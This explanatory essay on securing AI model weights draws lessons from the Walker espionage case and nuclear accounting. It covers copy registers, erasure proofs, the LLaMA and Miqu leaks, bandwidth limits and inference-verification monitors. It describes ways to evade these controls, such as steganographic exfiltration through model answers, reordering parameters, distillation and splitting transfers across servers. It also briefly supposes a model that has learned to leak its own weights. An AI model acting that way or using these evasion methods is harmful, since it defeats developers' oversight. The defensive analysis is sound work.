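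Users must immediately report incidents such as the loss, theft or capture of a key, or an operator's mistake that might help an outsider read messages. They must also report breaches of the two-person rule. Some lesser lapses, such as recording the destruction of loaded keys late, need only a note in the account's own files. The controlling authority uses the reports to decide quickly whether to treat a key as compromised and, as with an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, nobody has to prove a theft first.

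### How Walker copied the keys

In October 1967 Walker was a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), a reprint from the U.S. Naval Institute's history magazine, describes how he photocopied a key list with the following month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine, put the copy in his pocket and drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day. KGB officers compared the list's markings with those on NSA papers they had from another spy and concluded that it was genuine.

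The KGB later gave Walker a miniature camera and a device for reading the wiring of the KL-47's rotors. As an armed forces courier, he could take documents from the headquarters to his quarters, where he photographed them. He later recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow Navy radioman. When Whitworth found it hard to photograph documents unseen at a communications centre in Alameda, California, Walker bought a van with Soviet money so that Whitworth could photograph them in a parking lot near work.

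Whitworth was accused of selling material through Walker from 1975 to 1984, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Jerry Alfred Whitworth* (Boochever, 1988). *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*, a press report, reports the government's allegation that he received more than $332,000 and describes key lists and key cards as the most sensitive of the information.

Walker did not need to keep any originals. If he photographed a list and returned it, it would be in the safe at the next count and the inventory would balance. This is an inference from how he worked, not from Navy records, but it is consistent with the fact that inventories played no part in catching him. Laura Heath, a US Army major, reached a more general conclusion in her master's thesis on the Navy system that Walker exploited. Her abstract, reproduced in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting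 System* (Schneier, 2009), calls the auditing methods "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying".

In comments on an earlier post by Schneier (2005), several Navy veterans objected that Heath had confused two cipher machines. They may well be right, but that hardly affects her point about audits, because the ring sold keys for both machines and photographing either kind of key list leaves the original in place.

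Captain Esmond Smith of the US Navy argues in *Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997) that the NSA's procedures for handling keys would have given adequate protection if everyone had followed them. Background checks clearly failed, since Walker forged papers showing that his security clearance had been renewed. Stricter handling might also have kept him from being alone with the key lists. But even a perfect inventory would not have revealed that he had photographed a list, because the list itself would still have been present.

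An inventory is more useful for detecting missing authorised copies, provided that somebody carries it out. William Kampiles, a CIA clerk, sold the Soviets a classified manual on satellite surveillance for $3,000. According to Time's *Why the Ship of State Leaks*, the CIA then checked and could not find 13 other authorised copies. Regular counts should have revealed those gaps earlier. They would not have caught someone slipping a numbered document out over lunch to copy it, a method Admiral Thomas Moorer describes in the same article.

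### How the FBI found him

Because the originals stayed in place, the signs of a leak were in Soviet behavior. Smith reports that Soviet intelligence ships routinely turned up at the right time and place to watch American exercises, and that Soviet submarines and aircraft improved faster than US analysts had expected. Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, thought from the early 1970s that something was wrong, but he had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or patterns in the fleet's movements.

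Smith suggests that the NSA may have been reluctant to suspect systems and procedures it had introduced itself. Germany had the same problem in the Second World War. The service that investigated worries about its naval ciphers was also responsible for those ciphers, and it never discovered that the British were reading them. The IAEA doesn't have this problem with plutonium stores, because it doesn't run the stores it inspects. Smith recommended a permanent committee from several intelligence agencies to follow up unexplained foreign activity.

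Walker's wife, Barbara, found a bag of classified documents within a year of his first sale, and he admitted to her that he was spying. She went to the FBI only in November 1984, long after their divorce. The agent who interviewed her noted that she seemed to have been drinking and recommended no follow-up. A month later, a supervisor came across the report during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to Norfolk. The FBI tapped Walker's phones and arrested him on 20 May 1985, after he left 127 classified documents at a drop site. The documents came from the aircraft carrier Nimitz, where his son worked.

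The Navy then had to find out what it had lost. Complete custody records could show which keys Walker and Whitworth had access to, but not which ones they had photographed. In a plea deal, Walker agreed to describe his spying in detail. He claimed that he had mostly supplied old key lists, which the Navy guarded much less closely, though USNI News doubts that many commentators believe him.

About a month after the arrests, the head of the Navy said that the Navy had the problem "bounded". In July, Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB defector, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. The estimate of the loss therefore relied heavily on what a confessed spy and a defector were willing to say, whereas inspectors in Libya could weigh the recovered drums.

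### Changes in packaging and handling

A retired Navy cryptologist who commented on Schneier's 2005 post recalls that cryptographic material required two-person control after Walker's arrest. By then, he says, most safes for keys were a safe within a safe. The staff formed two groups, each with the combination to one of the locks, and someone from each group had to be available at all times, which he called a "scheduling nightmare". This is one man's recollection, but it agrees with the two-person rules in later manuals.

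Two custodians, like two seals on a cask, add much protection only if they fail independently, and a spy can recruit the person who holds the other combination. Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The second lock is still useful because he would have had to confide in a colleague before selling anything, which would have risked exposure. One of his recruits did later write anonymously to the FBI.

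Packaging can make copying harder too. A user pulls key tape out of its canister one segment at a time and cannot easily push it back. In 1967 Walker photocopied a paper list of the next month's settings. If the settings had been on tape inside a canister, he would have had to pull them out early, and the next user could have noticed. A canister therefore works rather like a seal for future keys. It does little to protect today's segment, which has to come out for use, or yesterday's segment until someone destroys it, and Walker said he mostly sold used keys.

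FAS's *Operations Billet Specialty*, a Navy course text, refers to national standards for keys under a Protective Packaging Program, but does not connect it with Walker. A commenter, David Winters, gives more credit to over-the-air rekeying, in which a station sends new encrypted keys by radio. He says that he and his colleagues defeated threats like Walker by discarding the old way of producing, distributing and handling keys. Winters is describing his own achievement, so his account warrants some caution. Over-the-air rekeying does leave fewer paper key lists to photograph, but somebody still has to guard the equipment that holds the keys.

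### Replacing an exposed key

If inspectors lose track of plutonium, they measure it again. Checking a key again would show only that the authorised copy is intact, so the remedy for lost custody is to replace the key. The Navy calls this emergency supersession. It can happen quickly because accounts hold later editions in reserve and one random key is as good as another.

Suppose a spy copies October's list of daily settings on 30 September, and the Navy finds out on 12 October. If every station changes to a new list at midnight, the stolen settings for 13 to 31 October become worthless. But no later precaution can stop anyone who recorded the Navy's radio traffic during the first twelve days from deciphering it with the stolen settings.

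How much this matters depends on how quickly the messages go out of date. Smith thinks many were months old by the time the Soviets read them, so their tactical value was probably doubtful. In his view, the worst damage came from what the Soviet Navy learned about its own weaknesses and about the next generation of American weapons. That knowledge stayed useful long after the ships mentioned in the messages had moved.

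A replacement key also has to be kept from whoever copied the first one. The Navy changed its keys on schedule throughout the Walker years, but Walker or Whitworth could photograph the new lists. By Walker's account, the KGB wanted only two deliveries a year, which would have limited its supply of current or future keys to a couple of months a year. But it could still use old lists to decipher recorded messages from the other months.

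Replacing the machines would have been much more expensive. In January 1968, Walker delivered a key list for the KW-7, another cipher machine. Later that month, North Korea captured the American spy ship Pueblo with a KW-7 on board and apparently sent equipment or documents from it to Moscow. According to USNI News, the Soviets then had continued access to American naval communications until the United States changed the whole system. Smith calls the cost of such a change "staggering" and says nobody would have undertaken it without hard evidence. He adds that the expense made people more inclined to believe the old system was secure, and that Walker and Whitworth would have passed on any new system anyway.

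### Replacing a model

A cryptographic key is useful only for messages encrypted with it, so an owner who suspects that someone has copied it can protect future messages by changing to another key. An AI developer that suspects someone has copied its weights can withdraw the model and train another, but a thief with suitable chips can still run the stolen copy without the developer's cooperation. In this respect, weights are more like recorded messages than like a key, because they are valuable in themselves and the owner cannot take them back.

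Encryption helps if the thief has only an encrypted file. The developer must then destroy that file's key or keep it secret for as long as the model is worth stealing. Encrypting the remaining files with a new key would protect those files, but the old key would still open the stolen one. If the thief has both the file and its key, replacing the key does not protect that copy.

When the concern is the developer's own service, replacing the model comes closer to what the Navy does. An attacker with a copy of the weights can search in private for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards and use them against the public version. Some of these attacks may stop working if the developer deploys a different model, but others may carry over, especially if the new model is a slightly retrained version of the old one.

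A stolen model also loses some of its value as better ones appear, much as old messages lose their tactical value. This protects a developer's commercial lead more than it protects the public. If a model can help someone break into computer systems, it can still do so after a better model comes out. Because the stolen model cannot be withdrawn, defenders would have to repair the weaknesses it exploits in every affected system. Some other dangerous uses may involve no weakness that defenders can repair.

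A Navy account has next month's keys in reserve, but developers don't normally have an equally capable, independently trained model to switch to. Training a replacement takes time and a great deal of computing power, so a developer that only suspected its model had been copied would have the same incentive as the Navy to find an innocent explanation. If the person who copied the first model still worked there, the replacement would be no safer.

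## Keeping an account of a weight file

A developer cannot recall a stolen model, so it has good reason to keep track of its own copies. It could account for them much as a nuclear plant accounts for plutonium, because each part of the nuclear method has a fairly close counterpart in a data centre. Such an account would reveal lost drives, forgotten copies and damaged files, but not a copy that someone had made and taken away.

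### Building the account

The developer first needs a boundary like that of a material balance area, which has known crossing points and a stock that someone can determine. A company network in which researchers move files between laptops and cloud services has neither. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for protecting models against the most capable states, proposes something closer to a material balance area. Every machine that needs direct access to the weights would sit in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network inside a single facility. Because the draft limits how much data can leave an enclave over a cable, larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which suit accounting because people can number, sign for and seal them. Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian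 with the highest level of vetting.

This boundary would be awkward for a developer that trains one model at several sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules may make such training infeasible, and mention a daily exchange of drives as a speculative alternative. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a similarly closed site for running finished models, with fixed software and few connections, but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

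The developer keeps the account in a copy register, which lists every authorised copy with its location and custodian. A useful entry would also give the device's serial number, the source copy, the people who authorised the new copy and, once the copy is deleted, the date of deletion. According to ASIS International, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires a simple version, a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold the parameters of unreleased models. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

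For the physical inventory, an auditor scans every drive inside the boundary and compares the files with the register. The auditor has to search by content because anyone can rename a file. That means reading everything, and a site with 100 petabytes of storage would need more than eleven days at 100 gigabytes a second. An auditor would probably read only the very large files, which would miss a model that someone had cut into small pieces.

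The hash identifies each copy. It is a few dozen characters long, however large the file, and a machine that reads two gigabytes a second can compute it for a two-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. The developer can therefore check every byte of every copy, whereas inspectors with 200 drums of plutonium have to draw a sample. The machine holding the file usually computes the hash, so a compromised machine could alter the file and return the old hash. An auditor with a trusted copy can prevent this by sending a fresh random number, which the machine must combine with the file before hashing.

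Encrypted storage is the closest equivalent to containment, although it does not stop anyone from copying the encrypted file. Anyone who wants usable weights needs the key, and a separate system can hold that key and record every request for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, sets out five levels of security. The second includes strong encryption, a key management system and a log that staff can add to but not edit. Such a log shows who decrypted the weights and when, but not what an authorised person then did with them. The Navy's custody records had the same weakness in the Walker case.

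### A ledger with one theft

Suppose a developer starts the quarter with five authorised copies of a model: a master copy, a backup, one at each of two sites that serve customers, and one with a team of testers. Staff make a new copy for a research team, and the testers delete theirs. An engineer then copies the master onto a private drive and takes it home. In the same quarter, a plutonium store that starts with 40 kg receives 8 kg, ships 8 kg and loses 8 kg to a thief.

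| | Copies of the model | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 5 | 40 kg |
| Increases | 1 | 8 kg |
| Decreases | 1 | 8 kg |
| Closing stock according to the records | 5 | 40 kg |
| Found at stocktaking | 5 | 32 kg |
| Difference | 0 | 8 kg |

The plutonium account shows a deficit of one significant quantity, but the theft of the weights changes no figure in the other column. The developer counted the opening inventory before the theft. Increases stay at one because the engineer did not register the new copy, and decreases stay at one because nobody deleted an extra copy. The stocktaking finds five copies because the master is still in place and the sixth copy is on the private drive at the engineer's home, outside the boundary that the equation covers.

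More careful measurement would not help. In "diversion into D", a thief leaves a false entry in the records, which an inspector will find by measuring the empty drum. The copy register in this example contains no false entry, so an inspector who hashed all five files would confirm that each was in its recorded location.

Copying can produce a surplus, though. If the engineer had first saved the extra copy on a server inside the boundary, a scan would have found six files where the register listed five, a difference of −1. A plutonium accountant worries mainly about missing material, but someone accounting for weights should worry at least as much about extra files. Once the engineer had moved the extra copy to the private drive and deleted it from the server, however, the account would have balanced again.

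### What the account can find

A missing drive shows up as a deficit, just as missing plutonium would. The register also records which copy was on the drive, who was responsible for it and whether staff had encrypted it. Finding the drive would resolve less than finding the drums did in Libya. RAND's examples of past equipment losses include a laptop that the US Department of Veterans Affairs recovered in 2006 with its data intact. Intact drums would have accounted for the uranium, but intact data cannot rule out a copy, because someone can copy a disk through a device that blocks writing and leave every file unchanged.

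Unregistered internal copies are probably much more common than lost drives. RAND expects that researchers may copy weights to another server to work with them, so a company may have several copies it does not track. Storage systems also make copies automatically, in backups, caches and snapshots (saved states of a whole disk). Like the plutonium that settles in a plant's pipes, these copies are known to exist but hard to quantify. Each group of chips running a model also has the weights in memory, so a service with 100 such groups has 100 working copies, and the number changes with demand. The simplest rule would be to count stored files in the register and keep a separate log of when each machine loads them.

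A hash also detects a change to a single bit, but it cannot distinguish a failing disk from someone tampering with the model's behaviour. Because weights are easy to copy, the developer can keep another copy, compare the file with it to see which parameters have changed, and restore the original.

The auditor has to match the register against the scan line by line, because errors can cancel out. If the register lists five copies, but one drive has disappeared and a researcher has made one unregistered copy, the scan still finds five, and comparing totals would miss both errors.

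Even a line-by-line match does not show who could read the files. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, according to a press report that RAND cites. An account of copies would not have revealed an exposure like that, because outsiders can download the authorised files without moving them.

### Why another count cannot close a gap

Suppose the system that records access to the weights fails from 2.00 to 2.40 one night. At 3.00 an auditor finds that all five copies are present and have the correct hashes. After a similar gap at a plutonium store, a full count would be very reassuring, but this auditor has learned only that nobody deleted or altered a copy.

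Suppose a manager puts the chance that someone took 8 kg of plutonium during a gap at 1%, and a stocktaking would reveal such a theft 90% of the time. If the books balance, the manager should lower that estimate to about 0.1%. With weights, the books still balance after someone copies the file, so a manager who began at 1% should still be at 1% after a scan, even if the scan is repeated every day for a year.

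Continuity of knowledge therefore matters more for weights than for uranium. If the seals on a drum of uranium fail, inspectors can re-verify its contents. For a weight file, the records of who had access and what left the building are the main evidence that nobody has taken a copy, and no later measurement of the file can replace them.

Only another record of the same 40 minutes can help. If the key management system was still working and released no key, a thief could have taken the backup only in encrypted form. That would clear the backup, provided nobody had obtained its key earlier or could do so later. It would not clear the copies that serve customers, because those machines already had decrypted weights in memory. The two records also have to be independent. If both were on a server that lost power at 2.00, both would have the same gap.

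If no such record exists, the developer can start a new one, as the IAEA would have to do for Iran's centrifuges. It could then account for what happened from that day on, but the doubt about the 40 minutes would remain for as long as the model was worth stealing. It would be sensible for the developer to set a rule, before the first failure, for how to treat a model that it might have lost. Assuming theft after every brief fault would be expensive, but never assuming it would make the record pointless.

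### Files that change form

A hash identifies a file, and the same model can exist in many different files. If someone changed the last bit of one parameter in a 70-billion-parameter model, nobody would notice a difference in the model's behaviour, but the hash would no longer match. Engineers routinely make much larger changes.

The simplest case is splitting the file. Developers often store a 140-gigabyte model in, say, 30 parts of just under 5 gigabytes each, and the register can list a hash for every part. If someone joins the parts and cuts them again at other points, none of the new pieces will match a listed hash. An auditor can still find them by searching for short runs of bytes from the original, but not if the pieces have been compressed or encrypted.

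Rounding the parameters to fewer bits (quantisation) also defeats a search for matching bytes. But the numbers stay close to their old values; 0.0137 might become 0.0125. An auditor who can read both files can convert them back to ordinary numbers and compare them position by position. The values will agree closely if one model comes from the other, and hardly at all if two teams trained their models independently. This is more like comparing two radiation fingerprints of a cask than reading a serial number, because the auditor has to judge how much resemblance is enough.

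The comparison usually works after fine-tuning too, because fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, normally changes the parameters only a little. Some methods leave the original parameters as they are and save the changes in a small separate file, which is useless without the original model.

A thief who expects such a comparison can defeat the simple version by reordering the model's internal units. Many of these units can change places, along with their connections, without affecting the model's output, but the reordered file would look unrelated to the original until the auditor matched the units up again. A thief can also copy a model without taking the file, by training a new model on the old one's answers. This method is called distillation, and the new parameters it produces need not resemble the old ones. RAND treats distillation as a separate way to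 obtain the model, which good security elsewhere does not prevent.

Changes of form are easier to account for with uranium than with weights, because inspectors at an enrichment plant can check what comes out against what went in. Converting a 140-gigabyte weight file into a 35-gigabyte one leaves the original in place, and nothing in the original shows that the second file exists. The U.S. Navy treats a change in a key's form as reproduction and requires approval for it. The same rule would make sense for weights, with each version listed on a new line in the register with a reference to the file it came from.

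### Proving that a copy is gone

A register also has to record deletions, which are harder to verify than the shipment of a drum. On most computers, deleting a file only marks its space as free, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Backups and snapshots may keep copies of the file for months.

Computer scientists have devised a stronger test called a proof of secure erasure. In a simple version for a drive that holds 4 terabytes:

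1. The auditor disconnects the drive from everything except the auditor's own machine.
2. The auditor fills it with 4 terabytes of random data.
3. The auditor sends a new random number and asks for a hash of that number together with all the data.
4. The auditor computes the same hash independently and compares the results.

If a 140-gigabyte model had remained hidden on the drive, there would have been room for only 3,860 gigabytes of the random data. Random data cannot be compressed, so the rest would not have fit, and the drive could not have computed the right hash without all the data. Writing the data takes a little over two hours at 500 megabytes a second.

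The proof depends on knowing the drive's true capacity. Solid-state drives have spare memory that ordinary commands do not reach. A 4-terabyte drive with 7% extra would have 280 gigabytes of it, enough to hide two copies of the model. The drive must also be isolated, because a hidden connection would let it store the random data elsewhere.

Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only one device. An auditor could show that no drive in the register still held the model, but someone could still have a copy at home. Plutonium differs here too. If inspectors watch a plant dilute 8 kg of it, they know that those 8 kg are not also somewhere else. Under the EU code, a developer no longer has to protect a model once the developer has securely deleted the weights. That is reasonable for the copies the developer controls, but other copies may still exist.

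Destroying an encryption key has a wider effect, because it makes every file encrypted with that key unreadable at once, including those on forgotten backups and lost drives. It does not affect decrypted copies, and it works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper, so proving that no copy of it exists is even harder than proving the same for the weights.

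### Fewer copies

A register is still useful, because a developer cannot encrypt, monitor or delete a copy it does not know about. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff from leading AI companies and specialists from national security agencies. One of the study's main recommendations for the second security level is to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, which it calls "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control".

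Each additional copy also raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 5% with five copies and nearly 40% with 50. The copies are also unlikely to be equally secure, and RAND points out that a model can be stolen through a less secure extra copy even if its protection is otherwise comprehensive. The most useful result of a first inventory may therefore be a list of copies to delete.

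Reducing the number of people with access is more controversial. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. As a partial solution, RAND suggests that staff work with the weights through software that lets them use the model but makes copying it difficult. This would guard against copying by an engineer listed in the ledger better than any inventory could. RAND includes such software only from its third security level, because the second is not designed to stop insiders.

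A short distribution list has a similar effect. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Outsiders used its most capable models over the internet without receiving the files. If a copy had appeared elsewhere, investigators would have had two organisations to examine.

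### The case against the nuclear analogy

Some critics think that methods based on controlling material are a poor fit for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in only a few places, whereas people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely. Trained models are software, and companies have a commercial incentive to make them widely available. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that moving reactors, fuel or centrifuges across a border is relatively easy to notice, but that AI models are digital, so their transfer is difficult to restrain in the same way.

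The theft of plutonium left a deficit in the ledger only because the thief could not take the material and also leave it behind. The objection is stronger for knowledge than for weights. An engineer can carry a model's design out of the building in memory, as RAND notes, but cannot memorise 70 billion numbers. In a later study, RAND found that the insights behind AI algorithms are harder to protect than weights because they are widely distributed. No copy register could cover them, and a rival with enough chips and data might use them to train a comparable model without stealing anything.

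But these critics are mainly arguing against international control of a technology, which is a much larger task than looking after one company's files. Klyman and Piliero say that very little can be done once a developer has released a model openly. Before that, the model may be a few files in a few buildings, and the developer can decide how many copies to make, where to put them and who may read them. Preventing the first unauthorised copy is easier than finding later ones, so the ease of copying is a reason for stricter custody before release, even though it makes an inventory after a theft nearly worthless.

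Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the IAEA can hold States to account because its inspectors verify measurable physical quantities, and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Tests can show that a model has a certain ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost is writing about what models can do, not where their files are, and files are easier to inspect because an auditor can identify a copy exactly. Outside the boundary, though, an auditor faces a similar limit and can prove that a copy exists but not that there is none.

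### Two leaks

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly two, that had leaked and could not be recovered. It cited press reports on Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. These cases show what a distribution record can contribute once a file has leaked, but they don't test a sealed enclave, because both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. The leak became known because the person responsible made it public. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is small enough for volunteers to share from their own computers.

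Meta would have known whom it had approved, and could have used that list as a register of recipients. An inventory of the researchers' copies would have found none missing. If everyone had received identical files, Meta could not have traced the leaked copy to one recipient by comparing files. It could have concluded only that the source was probably someone on the list, or someone who had got into a recipient's computer. By then many people had downloaded the files, so Meta could not have recovered them even if it had identified the source.

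The Mistral case began in late January 2024, when an unknown user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of one of Mistral's commercial models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that Miqu was an older Mistral model and said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Outsiders had recognised the model by its behaviour before anyone published a comparison with Mistral's own files.

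Mensch described the leaked copy as quantised and watermarked. A hash search would have found it only if Mistral had registered that exact quantised version. A watermark is a pattern deliberately placed in a model's parameters or output, and a well-made one can survive quantisation. If a developer gives each customer a slightly different mark and records who received which, a leaked copy can be traced to one customer. Mensch did not say how Mistral had traced the leak, but marks combined with distribution records would explain how he knew it came from a customer.

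Watermarks therefore solve part of the problem that identical files create, because they help only after someone finds a copy. Both of these leakers put their copies on public websites, but a government or company that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep it where nobody else could examine it.

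## Monitoring what leaves the data centre

If a thief keeps a stolen model private, outsiders have no copy to recognise, and the developer's inventory still balances because the original is in place. But the copy has to leave the building, and the developer can monitor the exits. Nuclear plants do this with radiation detectors at doors and gates, which can pick up plutonium in a bag or a vehicle. Because these detectors measure what passes through the exit rather than what remains in the store, they would work just as well if people could copy plutonium, provided every copy had to go out that way.

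Weights give off no radiation, and a thief can encrypt them so that they look like any other data. Their most noticeable feature is their size, which is 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each. Guards can search people for drives at the door, but monitoring the network requires a different method.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. The controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights. A thief then has to either send the weights slowly, which leaves more time for discovery, or use unusual amounts of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic called the controls preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make stealing weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker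 who otherwise had extensive control of its systems.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits on outbound data as experimental, while many of the company's other new controls follow established practice. To set the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Any developer would probably have to identify its outbound connections first, since it can't limit the ones it doesn't know about.

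Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded States that target the company specifically, and insiders who have or can request that access. It was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Exceptions to a bandwidth limit matter as much as the limit, because each is like a plant door without a radiation detector. Neither document gives the limit or the number of exceptions.

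Anthropic has since looked at isolating some of its machines completely. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) records that in May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) reported on 19 October that it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity. It planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments in the near future. The public roadmap omits some details to avoid informing attackers, and it does not describe the current state of the bandwidth limits.

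Comparable measures elsewhere are mostly proposals. The draft SL5 standard limits how much data can leave a weight enclave by cable. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed in 2024 that developers limit uploads from model servers to the minimum needed to meet customer demand.

The limit has to apply to all the exits together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 200 megabytes per server. If each server were limited to 1 megabyte a second, it could send its share in 200 seconds, and the servers together could send 10 gigabytes a second.

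### Why a byte limit is not enough

A service that answers customers has to send them data. Suppose that a service with a 2-terabyte model sends out 100 billion tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. At two bytes each, the daily output and the time it takes to match the size of the weight file are:

100 billion tokens × 2 bytes = 200 GB a day

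2,000 GB ÷ 200 GB a day = 10 days

The developer can't set the limit below 200 GB a day without turning customers away. A thief who controlled all the output could therefore send the whole file in ten days without exceeding the limit. The thief would also have to receive the answers, which is harder. If the thief's accounts received only 1% of the tokens, the theft would take 1,000 days. A byte limit can rule out a theft that takes an afternoon but not a slower one, because it doesn't distinguish stolen data from ordinary answers.

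The developer therefore also has to check the content. Simple filters can look for long strings of digits, or for text that a second language model assigns a low probability. Rinberg and colleagues consider these filters an easy first defence that a capable attacker can evade by hiding data in text that reads normally (steganography).

### Recomputing the answers

To write an answer, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The software generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that produces the same sequence each time it is used. With the same model, question and seed, a second machine should pick the same tokens. If the customer received different ones, someone may have changed the answer to carry hidden data.

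Running a trained model is called inference, so this kind of check is known as inference verification. Rinberg and colleagues propose the following procedure, which assumes that an attacker may have taken complete control of the servers running the model:

1. A gateway between those servers and the internet records every question and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and software.
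2. A separate verification server draws a random sample of the records and recomputes the answers with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The verification software scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to send it.
4. Security staff investigate if the differences exceed a set level.

Recomputing an answer takes less work than writing it, because the verification server already has the complete answer and can check all its tokens at once instead of producing them one after another. The developer also needs to check only a small sample, as long as the attacker can't predict which answers will be in it. If the example service sends 200 million answers a day and 1% of them carry hidden data, a random check of one answer in a thousand will include about 2,000 answers with hidden data.

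Even an honest server's answers often don't match perfectly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which changes with how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks. In the tests by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding could have changed the choice for about 2% of tokens. A thief could hide stolen data among these harmless mismatches, much as measurement error in a plutonium balance could hide a theft of plutonium.

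The verification server limits how much a thief can hide in the model's answers. If it would accept n tokens at a given point, the choice among them can convey at most log₂(n) bits. One acceptable token conveys nothing, two convey one bit and eight convey three. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, the average is 0.02 bits per token, compared with the 16 bits that two bytes can hold. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplification, because an attacker might find questions that leave more choices open.

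The tests used four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and 500 questions from real conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the output, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long as without the check. The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, under 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. If the example service checked every token, the higher rate would mean up to a billion false alarms a day and the lower one 10 million. Nobody could investigate that many alarms one by one, so a developer would need a rule for combining the results, which the paper leaves each developer to choose.

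The bound also assumes that the verification server and the records are secure, and that the thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as a stolen drive or a signal in the timing of the answers. The check would not help if the model itself had learned to reveal its weights, because the trusted copy would then give the same answer.

Keeping records of every answer can also conflict with promises to customers. Anthropic noted in its earlier goals that it offers many of its customers "zero data retention". A developer might be able to check those customers' answers within minutes and then delete them, but it could not review them after a failure.

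### When to raise the alarm

A patient thief might change so little that no single answer looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine weak evidence from many answers into a running score. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the software multiplies it by:

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a certain kind of suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly each answer affects the score. If q is 0.1 and λ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. When one answer in ten is suspicious, as on an honest server, the average factor is exactly 1 (0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8). If a thief's changes raise the proportion to three in ten, the score typically reaches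 200 after about 35 answers.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. If the average factor is no more than 1, the chance of this ever happening is at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The paper allows another 0.5% for the possibility that q was too low, which brings the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life to at most 1%. Simply testing each token gives no such guarantee, because even a rare error will eventually occur if the software repeats the test often enough. The actual monitor averages seven of these scores and adjusts λ as evidence comes in.

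The tests covered four models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each setting, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues drew 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers from a pool of 250. None of the honest streams set off the alarm. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could make the changes look more like rounding differences, and the results then depended heavily on the model:

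| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% |

The two models on which the attack mostly escaped also produced more harmless mismatches, which gave the attacker more cover.

For comparison, the same tests included the classification from the 2025 paper, with an alarm whenever one token fell into its most serious class. This raised false alarms in 98% to 100% of honest streams. The result is little evidence of how the 2025 method would perform if used better, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose the single-token rule themselves.

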